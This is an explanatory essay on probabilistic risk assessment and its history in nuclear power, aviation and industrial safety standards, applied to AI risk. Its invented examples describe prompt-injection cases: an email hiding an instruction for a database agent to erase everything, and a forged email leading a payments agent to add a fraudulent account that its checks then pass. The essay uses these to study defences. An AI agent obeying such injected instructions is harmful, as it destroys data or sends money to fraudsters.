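# Probabilistic risk assessment for AI and its use as a basis for standards

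## What probabilistic risk assessment is and what a standard could use it for

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a harmful chain of events is and how much harm it would do. An analyst lists the ways a system could cause harm, breaks each into steps, assigns a probability to each step and combines the results. Engineers first applied it on a large scale to nuclear power, in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Researchers are now adapting it to advanced AI, and some want regulation to draw on it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system in which developers model the risks of their systems and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

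### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner.

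In AI, one example of a hazard would be a model's ability to find exploitable flaws in software. A high score on a test of that ability is evidence about the hazard, but doesn't by itself give the likelihood or amount of harm. Touzet and colleagues criticize most published attempts to estimate AI risk for stopping at capability scores, which they argue are inputs to a risk model, not its output. The scores don't include a scenario, which is a specified chain of events from the hazard to a harm. A scenario covers who uses the ability, against whom, and what has to go right for the attacker.

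ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines risk differently, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, an effect that can be good or bad. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, borrow the general structure of ISO 31000 but prefer the safety definition for advanced AI, because the main aim there is to protect people.

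### Three questions

The definition that most PRA work starts from is Kaplan and Garrick's. To ask about the risk of some course of action, they wrote, is to ask three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

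Kaplan recalled in *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997) that a Society for Risk Analysis committee spent four years trying to define "risk" and then gave up. His own example of a risk triplet was a fire or explosion, a likelihood of 0.01 percent, and a loss of $100,000 with two people injured. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the three questions that such a triplet answers (what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be). It still used them when *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) described its practice.

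An obvious objection is that nobody can list every scenario. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this objection, which Garrick later called the foremost criticism of quantitative risk analysis. They added a category called "other" for scenarios the analyst has not thought of. The analyst gives this category a probability too, using the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. This is evidence, but it is weak when the feared event is rare. Twenty years without a surprise is strong evidence against a rate of one surprise a year, but almost none against a rate of one in ten thousand years. The record for AI is shorter, and it comes largely from systems that newer ones have replaced.

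### Event trees and fault trees

Analysts mostly use two kinds of diagram to build scenarios and quantify them. One is the event tree, which starts from an initiating event, such as an attempted attack or a component failure, and runs forward in time, branching at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works.

Take an invented case. A company lets an AI agent manage its customer database, and now and then somebody hides an instruction in an incoming email that tells the agent to erase everything. Suppose this happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade on average. A software filter screens what the agent reads, and misses such an instruction with probability 0.05. Human reviewers must then approve any deletion. When the filter has missed the instruction, they wave the deletion through with probability 0.02. The company loses its data only if both safeguards fail:

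0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001 a year

That is once in ten thousand years on average. Other initiating events, such as an employee with a grudge, would have their own trees. To get the total frequency of losing the database, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the paths, across every tree, that end in that loss. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the same procedure for damage to a reactor core.

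A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a bad outcome back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The analyst joins these causes with logic gates. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough. For example, the filter misses the instruction if it is down (probability 0.01) or if it is running and misreads the text (0.04). These cannot happen together, so the probability of a miss is their sum, 0.05. An AND gate means that every cause must be present. If two reviewers have to approve a deletion, and the first overlooks the problem with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1, both overlook it with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of an event tree.

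The multiplication is correct only if the second reviewer is just as careful when the first has already signed. A reviewer who only checks for a colleague's signature adds almost nothing, so the true figure is close to 0.2. For this reason, nuclear analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable several components at once.

Applying PRA to AI raises a further difficulty, because classical PRA assumes that analysts can identify failure modes in advance, as they can for a valve that may stick open or shut. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) judges this assumption a poor fit, without significant adaptation, for language models that work in open-ended settings and whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect. An analyst can still draw an event tree that covers the filters, reviewers and attackers around such a model. A fault tree for the model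 itself is much harder to draw, since there is no list of parts whose failures would explain why it obeyed the email.

### Expected loss and the chance of a large loss

Many engineers define risk more simply, as probability multiplied by consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives both this definition and the more general one. Adding these products over all scenarios gives the expected loss, which is an average per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought defining risk this way was misleading, and the example of the invented company shows why once each branch of its tree has a cost (also invented).

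| What happens | Times a year | Loss in dollars | Times a year that the loss is this large or larger | Expected loss, dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter catches the instruction | 0.095 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 95 |
| The filter misses it, the reviewers catch it | 0.0049 | 20,000 | 0.005 | 98 |
| Both miss it | 0.0001 | 50,000,000 | 0.0001 | 5,000 |

The expected loss is 5,193 dollars a year, though the company will never lose that amount in any year. About 96 percent of it comes from an event that happens on average once every ten thousand years. A leaking roof that cost exactly 5,193 dollars every year would have the same expected loss but no chance of ruining the company.

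The fourth column distinguishes the two cases. Kaplan and Garrick call the plot of this column against the size of the loss a risk curve. It shows, for every amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. They held that the curve is the risk and that its average is only a summary. One design can be better than another against small losses but worse against large ones, in which case neither is simply safer. A body that wants to set a risk limit, a maximum probability for a given amount of harm, therefore has to choose which amounts of harm it cares about. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler definition has one practical advantage, since a single number is easy to compare with a numerical goal.

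### What kind of number it is

The 0.0001 in the example is a frequency, an average number of occurrences per unit of time. The actual number varies from one period to another. If attacks come independently at a steady rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one in a given decade is about 63 percent, and some decades will have two or three.

Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, as distinct from a frequency. They define its scale with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.2 means being as confident of it as of drawing number 200 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. This lets an analyst assign probabilities to events that have no track record, such as Kaplan's example of a single mission to Mars. Kaplan preferred to use probability and frequency together. The analyst assumes the event has a true but unknown frequency and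 distributes probability over the values that frequency might have.

Two kinds of uncertainty apply here. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation. Someone who knew the attack rate was exactly 0.1 still could not tell which year would bring an attack, and studying the rate further would not remove that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the rate is 0.1 or 0.5, and data can reduce it. Siu and colleagues add that where to draw the line between the two is partly the modeller's decision. Touzet and colleagues think the uncertainty for AI is largely epistemic. Historical data are scarce, outside researchers often lack access to the models, and developers fit models to data instead of designing them part by part.

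Epistemic uncertainty can make compliance with a limit depend on whether the median or the mean estimate is used. Siu and colleagues work through a hypothetical reactor whose core damage frequency probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year (the 5th and 95th percentiles of a skewed distribution). The median is 1 in 100,000 a year, but unlikely high values pull the mean up to 2.7 in 100,000. If the limit were 2 in 100,000, the reactor would meet it only if the median were used, even though both figures come from the same distribution. NRC guidance specifies the mean as the figure to compare with its guidelines.

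Kaplan and Garrick answered the worry that such numbers are merely personal by arguing that two rational observers with exactly the same information must arrive at the same curves. That may be true of ideal reasoners, but two AI companies, or a company and its regulator, do not share all their evidence and have no agreed way of turning a test score into a probability.

### What a standard is, and three things it can fix

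A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed requirements, methods or terms. ASTM International (2024), an American standards organisation, also requires in its definition that the document come out of a consensus process. ISO and IEC, the two best-known international bodies, are federations of national standards organisations. Their technical committees, which interested members may join, draft the standards. Professional societies write standards too. According to IEEE's *Standards Categories*, compliance is voluntary unless a regulator or legislature adopts the standard, which gives it legal force.

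ISO/IEC's guide says drafters should decide early who will assess the risk. The committee can assess hazards it already knows and write the result into a product requirement for manufacturers to follow, or it can leave the assessment to the manufacturer. A committee would struggle to assess AI risks itself, because the hazards are new and models change more often than committees usually meet. So developers would probably produce the estimates, and somebody would have to compare them.

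AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* sorts standards by purpose, from establishing shared vocabulary to making products compatible. Three possible functions matter most for risk estimates.

A standard can prescribe a process for identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks, and for keeping records. ISO 31000 does this, as do its AI counterparts, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. Ziosi and colleagues say the two AI standards were written largely before general-purpose systems appeared. A process standard can leave open whether the result is a probability or an adjective such as "small", which Paté-Cornell (2025) describes as the usual output of a qualitative assessment.

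A standard can also set a numerical limit. One of the NRC's safety goals does this, although it is a regulator's policy, not a standards body's. For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the total risk of prompt death that Americans generally face.

Finally, a standard can govern how people make an estimate: which scenarios they must include, what data they may use, how they treat uncertainty, and who reviews the work. Two American engineering societies, ASME and ANS, wrote such a standard for nuclear PRA, and the NRC endorsed it. This kind of standard resembles a test method in materials engineering. NIST's *Types of ASTM Documents* distinguishes a test method from a specification, which lists requirements that a material or product has to satisfy. A minimum strength requirement for steel is of little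 use unless everyone measures strength in the same way.

If a standard sets a risk limit but not how to estimate the risk, two assessors can reach opposite results for the same system, with no rule for deciding who is right. Suppose the invented company's limit for losing the database is 0.001 a year. One assessor accepts the figures above, gets 0.0001, and passes the system. Another notices that the reviewers tend to trust whatever the filter has let through, puts their failure probability at 0.5 instead of 0.02, gets 0.0025, and fails it.

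Numerical limits on AI risk would require sufficiently comparable estimates, and it is an open question whether anyone can write estimation rules that produce them. Competent teams with the same system and the same evidence would need to agree nearly always on whether the system exceeds the limit, even if their estimates differed. AI risk estimation does not yet meet that test. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, even though the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already calls for state-of-the-art methods.

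If the answer is no, PRA would still be useful in process standards, because drawing the trees can expose a weak safeguard whatever probabilities are assigned to the branches. Even the NRC, which has decades of practice and far better data, never bases a decision on PRA results alone.

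## How nuclear power and aviation wrote risk estimates into standards

American nuclear regulators took almost three decades to get from their first full set of risk estimates to a standard for making them. Producing the first set had itself taken several attempts. In 1957 a government laboratory calculated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at around one in a million a year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

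In the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated the probability of a major reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history prepared for the NRC, calls these numbers impossibly optimistic. The AEC attributed the error to common-cause failures, in which one shared fault disables several safeguards at once, and did not publish the work.

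### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC tried again on a larger scale. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. Before the study came out, Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC published the study in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known by its report number, WASH-1400.

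The analysts reasoned that a large amount of radioactivity could escape only if the reactor's fuel melted, so they drew event trees for whatever might lead to a melt. Some trees began with a loss of coolant, for example from a broken pipe, and continued through the failure of the emergency cooling system. Others began with a "transient", an event such as a power cut that forces the reactor to shut down. Fuel goes on producing heat after a shutdown, so it can still melt if the systems that remove this heat fail. Because nobody had data on the failure of whole cooling systems, the team used fault trees to estimate those probabilities from records of pumps, pipes and valves and from estimates of human error. It then combined the possible releases with weather records and census data in 140,000 ways.

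The estimated probability of a core melt was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year across the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. A melt was more likely than many experts had assumed, but its consequences were milder. The typical melt would kill nobody in the short term. The estimated chance of an accident with 10 or more early deaths was 1 in 3 million per reactor per year, and the chance of one with 1,000 or more was 1 in 100 million. These are points on the kind of risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick later described.

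The team did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, but its executive summary plotted reactor accidents beside fires, plane crashes and meteorites, with the reactors far below nearly everything else. The plots of deaths counted only those soon after an accident. A later table listed about 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades after an accident with a probability of one in a million.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

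After complaints in Congress, the NRC asked seven experts, including earlier critics and defenders of WASH-1400, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. But they thought the study's uncertainty bounds on accident probabilities, a factor of five in either direction, were "greatly understated". They found that the data were thin, the treatment of common-cause failures was inadequate, and some of the statistics were wrong.

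The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which would make its estimate too high, but it also treated common-cause failures weakly, which would make it too low. Operating experience could not settle the question either. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, but even a true rate of 1 in 100 a year would leave about a 5 percent chance of seeing none over that period. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a rate well below the upper limit set by experience.

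The industry's response supports half of the criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* defended the study as pessimistic, with a mean that was probably 12 times too high, but also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues also complained that nobody could follow a calculation through the report from beginning to end, which had severely hampered outside review. The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew any endorsement of the report's executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision.

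Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that normally supplied cooling water failed, the backup pumps did not work, and a relief valve stuck open while the control panel showed it closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators turned off pumps they needed. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, dates the revival of PRA to this accident, because WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

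The accident only partly vindicated WASH-1400. Bartel notes that the study had analysed a different make of reactor and had not included the sequence that occurred. But WASH-1400 had correctly shown that small leaks mattered more than the sudden rupture of a large pipe, which had worried regulators most. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had criticised the NRC for not reflecting this result in its research or its rules.

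### Safety goals and the figures beneath them

Even with better estimates, regulators still had to decide how low a risk had to be. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes the agency's attempts to set that level. In 1983, the NRC adopted an objective for a two-year trial that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year of reactor operation. The agency prohibited using its safety goals in licensing during the trial.

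The final policy of 1986 dropped the core-melt figure. It kept two goals stated in words, chiefly that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to life and health, and two numbers for judging whether plants met them. The first was the limit on prompt deaths described in the previous section, 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The second applied the same percentage to cancer deaths among people living within ten miles. These limits are roughly 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for cancer death. The policy was not a regulation, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper from 2000, but it influenced how the agency decided whether existing plants had to make improvements.

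Checking a plant directly against the health figures is hard. Nuclear analysts divide PRA into three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core is damaged, Level 2 how much radioactivity escapes, and Level 3 the effects on people and property. The NRC describes the uncertainty as relatively small at Level 1 and greatest at Level 3, where the result depends on factors such as wind direction. The agency therefore came to rely on two subsidiary figures from Levels 1 and 2. The frequency of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that of a large early release below 1 in 100,000. "Early" means before people nearby can evacuate.

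Dividing each health goal by the matching accident frequency gives the risk of death that the goal allows once the accident has happened. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, a plant meets the prompt-death goal as long as such a release would kill, on average, fewer than 1 in 20 of the people living within a mile. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, the plant meets the cancer goal as long as core damage would give fatal cancer to fewer than 1 in 50 of those within ten miles. The NRC could therefore regulate an event whose frequency it could estimate fairly well, provided that its assumptions about the resulting harm were conservative enough. For an AI system, an intermediate event might be the theft of a model or the failure of all its safeguards, but nobody has comparable evidence on how often such an event would lead to a given amount of harm.

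In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published NUREG-1150, which examined five plants using 15 years of additional research and operating data. The NRC had commissioned a peer review of the draft because the results would guide its policy on severe accidents. The estimated risk of prompt death from a typical pressurised-water reactor was about 2 in 100 million a year, one twenty-fifth of the goal. Bartel describes the results as similar to those of WASH-1400, though the plants appeared safer.

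By 1998 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was willing to use risk estimates for individual plants. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers requests to change a plant's licence, for example to keep a pump out of service for longer. The guide treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than 1 in a million a year as very small. It allows the NRC to consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 a year if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000. The change must also preserve safety margins and several layers of protection.

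### A standard for the analysis itself

Once decisions depended on risk differences of one in a million, the quality of the analysis mattered a great deal. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised nuclear regulation, pointed to sister plants of the same design whose risk estimates differed by a factor of 13. It also objected that the assessments assumed workers would make far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

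ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, published a standard for nuclear PRA in 2002 and later editions jointly with the American Nuclear Society (ANS). The ASME/ANS standard sets no maximum core damage frequency, so a dangerous plant could meet every requirement if its analysts estimated the danger properly.

The standard divides a PRA into elements, such as initiating events, human reliability and data, and lists requirements for each. Many requirements vary by capability category, of which the 2009 edition has three. The categories differ in how detailed, realistic and plant-specific the analysis must be. For failure data on important components, an analyst can largely use industry-wide figures under Category I, but must combine them with the plant's own record under Category II. Category I may be enough for a user who only wants a rough ranking, but the NRC looks for Category II in most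 licensing applications.

Another requirement is that when one accident sequence contains several human errors, the analyst must assess whether they depend on each other and calculate their joint probability. In the previous section's invented company, an assessor following this rule could not simply multiply the two reviewers' failure rates.

A plant model can generate more failure combinations than a computer can handle, so analysts discard those below a cut-off frequency. The standard requires them to keep lowering the cut-off until the total frequency settles. It gives the example of a tenfold reduction in the cut-off that changes the result by less than 5 percent.

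The standard also requires peer review by people who did not do or directly supervise the work. They check it against each requirement. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, first issued in 2004, endorses the standard with some exceptions and clarifications. A plant operator that follows the guide can expect NRC staff to concentrate on the assumptions that matter most to its application instead of repeating the whole analysis.

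The standard narrows the differences between analysts without removing them. It mostly sets out what an analysis has to achieve and leaves the choice of method open, so two competent teams can comply and still disagree about, say, how often operators misread a gauge. The standard also relies on decades of records for pumps and valves that many plants share. An AI equivalent could copy the rules on dependence, documentation and independent review almost at once, but the rules on data would be much harder to copy.

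### Aviation's limit and its exception for software

American and European rules for large airliners require any failure condition that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable" and not to result from a single failure. Official guidance translates "extremely improbable" into an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The figure applies to each such condition separately, not to the aircraft as a whole.

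European aviation guidance derives its limit for catastrophic failures from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems, or about one per 10 million hours. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse. They arbitrarily assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion flight hours. The limit is rough, but it has proved workable because every manufacturer designs to the same figure.

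Less severe failures have looser limits. The same severity scale determines how carefully a manufacturer has to develop the software involved, under the DO-178C standard. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the standard in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE.

| Severity of the failure | Approximate limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
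| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and having someone other than the author check the work. At Level A, tests must show that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome on its own. But meeting all 71 objectives does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion for the software, and DO-178C explicitly rules out deriving failure rates from software levels for use in the aircraft's safety assessment. Engineers calculate failure probabilities for the hardware. They develop the software with the required rigour but assign no probability to its design errors.

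Failure rates are harder to estimate for software than for mechanical parts. Valves wear out and fail at random, so data from many similar valves yield a failure rate. A software error, however, is present from the start and causes trouble whenever certain inputs occur. Showing by testing, with 95 percent confidence, that software fails less than once per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years on one machine.

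The Boeing 737 MAX showed that rigour also has limits. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down on the reading of a single sensor, and it did so before two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The software worked as specified, but the severity rating was wrong, and that rating determined both the permitted probability of an unintended activation and the rigour required.

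Aviation assigns no failure probability to software that engineers wrote line by line, so anyone who assigns one to a language model should justify it. Aviation's levels of rigour are also hard to apply to language models. A handful of prompts will run nearly all of a neural network's code, but the network's behaviour depends on billions of fitted numbers and hardly at all on which lines execute, so full test coverage of the code would reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves.

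AI failures are easier to estimate in one respect, because many are common enough to count. If the invented company's filter misreads 4 percent of hidden instructions, a test with 1,000 examples would measure that rate to within about one percentage point. The estimate would hold only while real attacks resembled the examples, and attackers have a strong incentive to make theirs different. Measured rates may therefore be usable for frequent failures under known conditions. For rare or adversarial failures, AI developers are in roughly the same position as software engineers working under DO-178C, without a failure rate they can rely on.

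### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, is used in factories, chemical plants and railways. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL), which sets a numerical range for how often the function may fail dangerously. The table below has one column for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shut-off, and another for functions in frequent or continuous use.

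| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose pressure in a tank reaches a dangerous level once in ten years, and the owner will accept a burst no more than once in 20,000 years. The shut-off valve and its controls may fail at most 5 of every 10,000 times they are needed, which requires SIL 3. The standard leaves the choice of the acceptable figure to the owner, the industry or the regulator.

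Here, too, the calculated number covers random hardware failures. For software, IEC 61508 lists development techniques and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

### Five industries compared

Touzet and colleagues found this mixture of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five fields they examined. They call a requirement deterministic if the system must pass a set test no matter how likely the event in question is.

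| Field | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Withstand chosen accidents, such as a major pipe break, under pessimistic assumptions | PRA of thousands of scenarios |
| Civil aviation | Climb safely after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | Likelihood and severity ratings for hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring the chance of an attack | Simulated losses in money |
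| Finance | Survive a prescribed recession or market fall | Loss that a bank should exceed on, say, only 5 percent of days |
| US Navy submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selective use for new technology, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The comparison is useful, but it stretches the idea of a deterministic requirement. Cybersecurity fits the pattern only loosely, because a severity score for a software flaw guarantees nothing. The submarine programme SUBSAFE, by contrast, excludes probabilistic assessments from certification entirely because nobody can verify them.

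Touzet and colleagues argue from this pattern that AI needs both kinds of requirement, and that the probability of some harms must be zero. They acknowledge that current AI systems can't supply the necessary proofs, and call for research into systems that could. But the fixed tests in other industries don't guarantee zero probability. They show that a design survives the events its engineers chose. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami was larger than the plant could withstand, and three reactors melted down. Probabilistic analysis doesn't automatically prevent the same error. WASH-1400 rated tsunamis a negligible risk on the grounds that coastal plants must be designed for the largest expected waves.

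### How much of the improvement PRA can claim

Touzet and colleagues say risk modelling partly explains the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. The evidence does not support a much stronger claim, and it is clearest for particular repairs. In WASH-1400's pressurised-water reactor, the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown was a problem with check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. Lewis and colleagues reported that this problem had already been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. WASH-1400 also drew attention to the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, and the NRC issued a rule on that in 1988, 13 years after the study.

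Beyond such cases, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety came from risk assessment. After Three Mile Island, American plants also improved operator training, redesigned control rooms and began to share their operating experience systematically. Airliners gained better engines, flight simulators and systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Falling PRA estimates cannot settle the question, because better data and less pessimistic models can lower an estimate even if the plant stays the same. Observed accident rates are a more independent check, but they are difficult to use for rare events.

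The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is evidence against giving PRA most of the credit for safety improvements. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and set up SUBSAFE after the last of these, the *Thresher*, sank. It has since lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. This large improvement coincided with strict requirements and physical evidence, and the certificates included no probabilities. However, the Navy already understood the important ways the hulls and pipes it certified could fail.

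PRA has contributed most where engineers knew of many dangers but had misjudged which ones mattered. Reactor designers had always known that a small pipe could leak, but they needed the estimates to see that small leaks deserved more attention than the large rupture they had spent years preparing for. That finding held up, although even the study's defenders thought its error bars were far too narrow.

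## Hazard identification and capability thresholds compared with probability estimates

A probability estimate covers only the scenarios the analyst has thought of. Reactor engineers already knew of most of the important dangers when they began to estimate probabilities in the 1970s, but developers of AI agents are much less sure what dangers their systems pose. Engineers in many industries list dangers through hazard identification, a systematic search for what could go wrong that doesn't consider how likely it is. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that for software-heavy systems this search is more useful than probability estimates, which can badly mislead.

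The methods are easier to compare using an invented example, in which a wholesaler lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices that arrive by email, matches them to orders and prepares bank payments. A software check blocks any payment to an account that is not on the company's list of suppliers. A clerk then approves each payment on a screen that shows the supplier's name, the amount and the result of the check. Because suppliers sometimes change banks, the agent may also update the account numbers on the list.

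### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US armed forces issued a procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, and carmakers still use the method widely. A team lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and works out what each failure would do to the whole. In the common version, the team then rates every failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect in time. The product of the ratings is the risk priority number. The wholesaler's worksheet might begin like this:

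| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Misreads an amount | A supplier gets too much | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60 |
| Bank connection | Sends a payment twice | A supplier gets double | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 |
| List check | Crashes and lets everything through | Money can go to a stranger | 8 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Clerk | Approves without looking | A wrong payment goes out | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |

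This takes little work to produce, and it shows the wholesaler that the clerk is a concern. But the numbers mean less than they seem to, because the ratings only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4. A failure rated 9 for severity and 2 for occurrence gets the same number as one rated 2 for severity and 9 for occurrence, though the first might bankrupt the company and the second might cost it a few dollars a week. The American and German car industries dropped the number from their joint handbook in 2019 and replaced it with a table that gives the most weight to severity.

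The worksheet has a worse gap because the team considers failures one at a time. A careful team would probably add a row for the agent accepting a forged change of bank details, but it would give the row a low number because it would expect the list check and the clerk to catch the mistake. Neither control would help, because the agent would already have put the forged account on the list.

### Hazard and operability studies

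Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. A team goes through a plant section by section and applies a fixed set of guide words to what is meant to happen in each one. For coolant flowing through a pipe, "no" means no flow, "more" means too much flow and "reverse" means flow in the wrong direction. The team records the possible causes of each deviation, its consequences and the existing safeguards.

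The guide word "other than" would lead the wholesaler's team to consider a payment of the right amount to the wrong account. This improves on FMEA because nobody has to assume that a part has broken. But the team would probably write down the same two safeguards, and any objection would depend on someone in the room knowing who keeps the supplier list up to date.

### System-theoretic process analysis

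Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. The analyst treats safety as a problem of control, in which people and software give commands and harm follows when a command is wrong for the situation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four steps.

The analyst begins with the losses the people involved want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions, which is narrower than the usual "source of possible harm". The wholesaler's loss is money paid to someone it doesn't owe. The hazard is that the system will pay an account nobody has verified. Reversing the hazard gives the rule that the system must never pay an unverified account.

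The next step is to diagram who controls what and what information comes back. The clerk controls payments by approving them, knowing only whether the account has passed the check. The check compares the account with a list that the agent edits. The diagram makes it hard to miss that the agent both proposes the account and maintains the record that is supposed to confirm it.

In the third step the analyst asks of every command how it could be unsafe, in four set ways. These are the results for the agent's change of an account number:

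| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't make the change | The supplier has closed its old account and goes unpaid |
| The agent makes the change when it shouldn't | The new number came from a forged email |
| The agent makes the change at the wrong time | It comes after the clerk's approval but before the bank sends the money |
| The change lasts too long | A temporary account stays on the list after the supplier has given it up |

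Finally, the analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. In the forged email case, the agent followed its instructions, the check correctly found the account on the list, and the clerk relied on the check as the designers intended, but the money was still lost. The remedy is a new requirement for an employee to confirm each change by calling a telephone number already on file. The analysis does not show how often forged emails arrive, or whether they matter more than an outdated temporary account.

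### The same system in a probabilistic risk assessment

Suppose 12 forged emails arrive a year and the agent accepts 1 in 20. An analyst who counts the check and the clerk as separate safeguards might estimate that the check misses a bad account 1 time in 100 and the clerk 1 time in 10:

12 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0006 a year

That is one successful fraud in about 1,700 years. An analyst who has seen the STPA diagram knows that the check will pass every forged account the agent has accepted. The clerk, seeing the pass, might approve 9 in 10:

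12 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.54 a year

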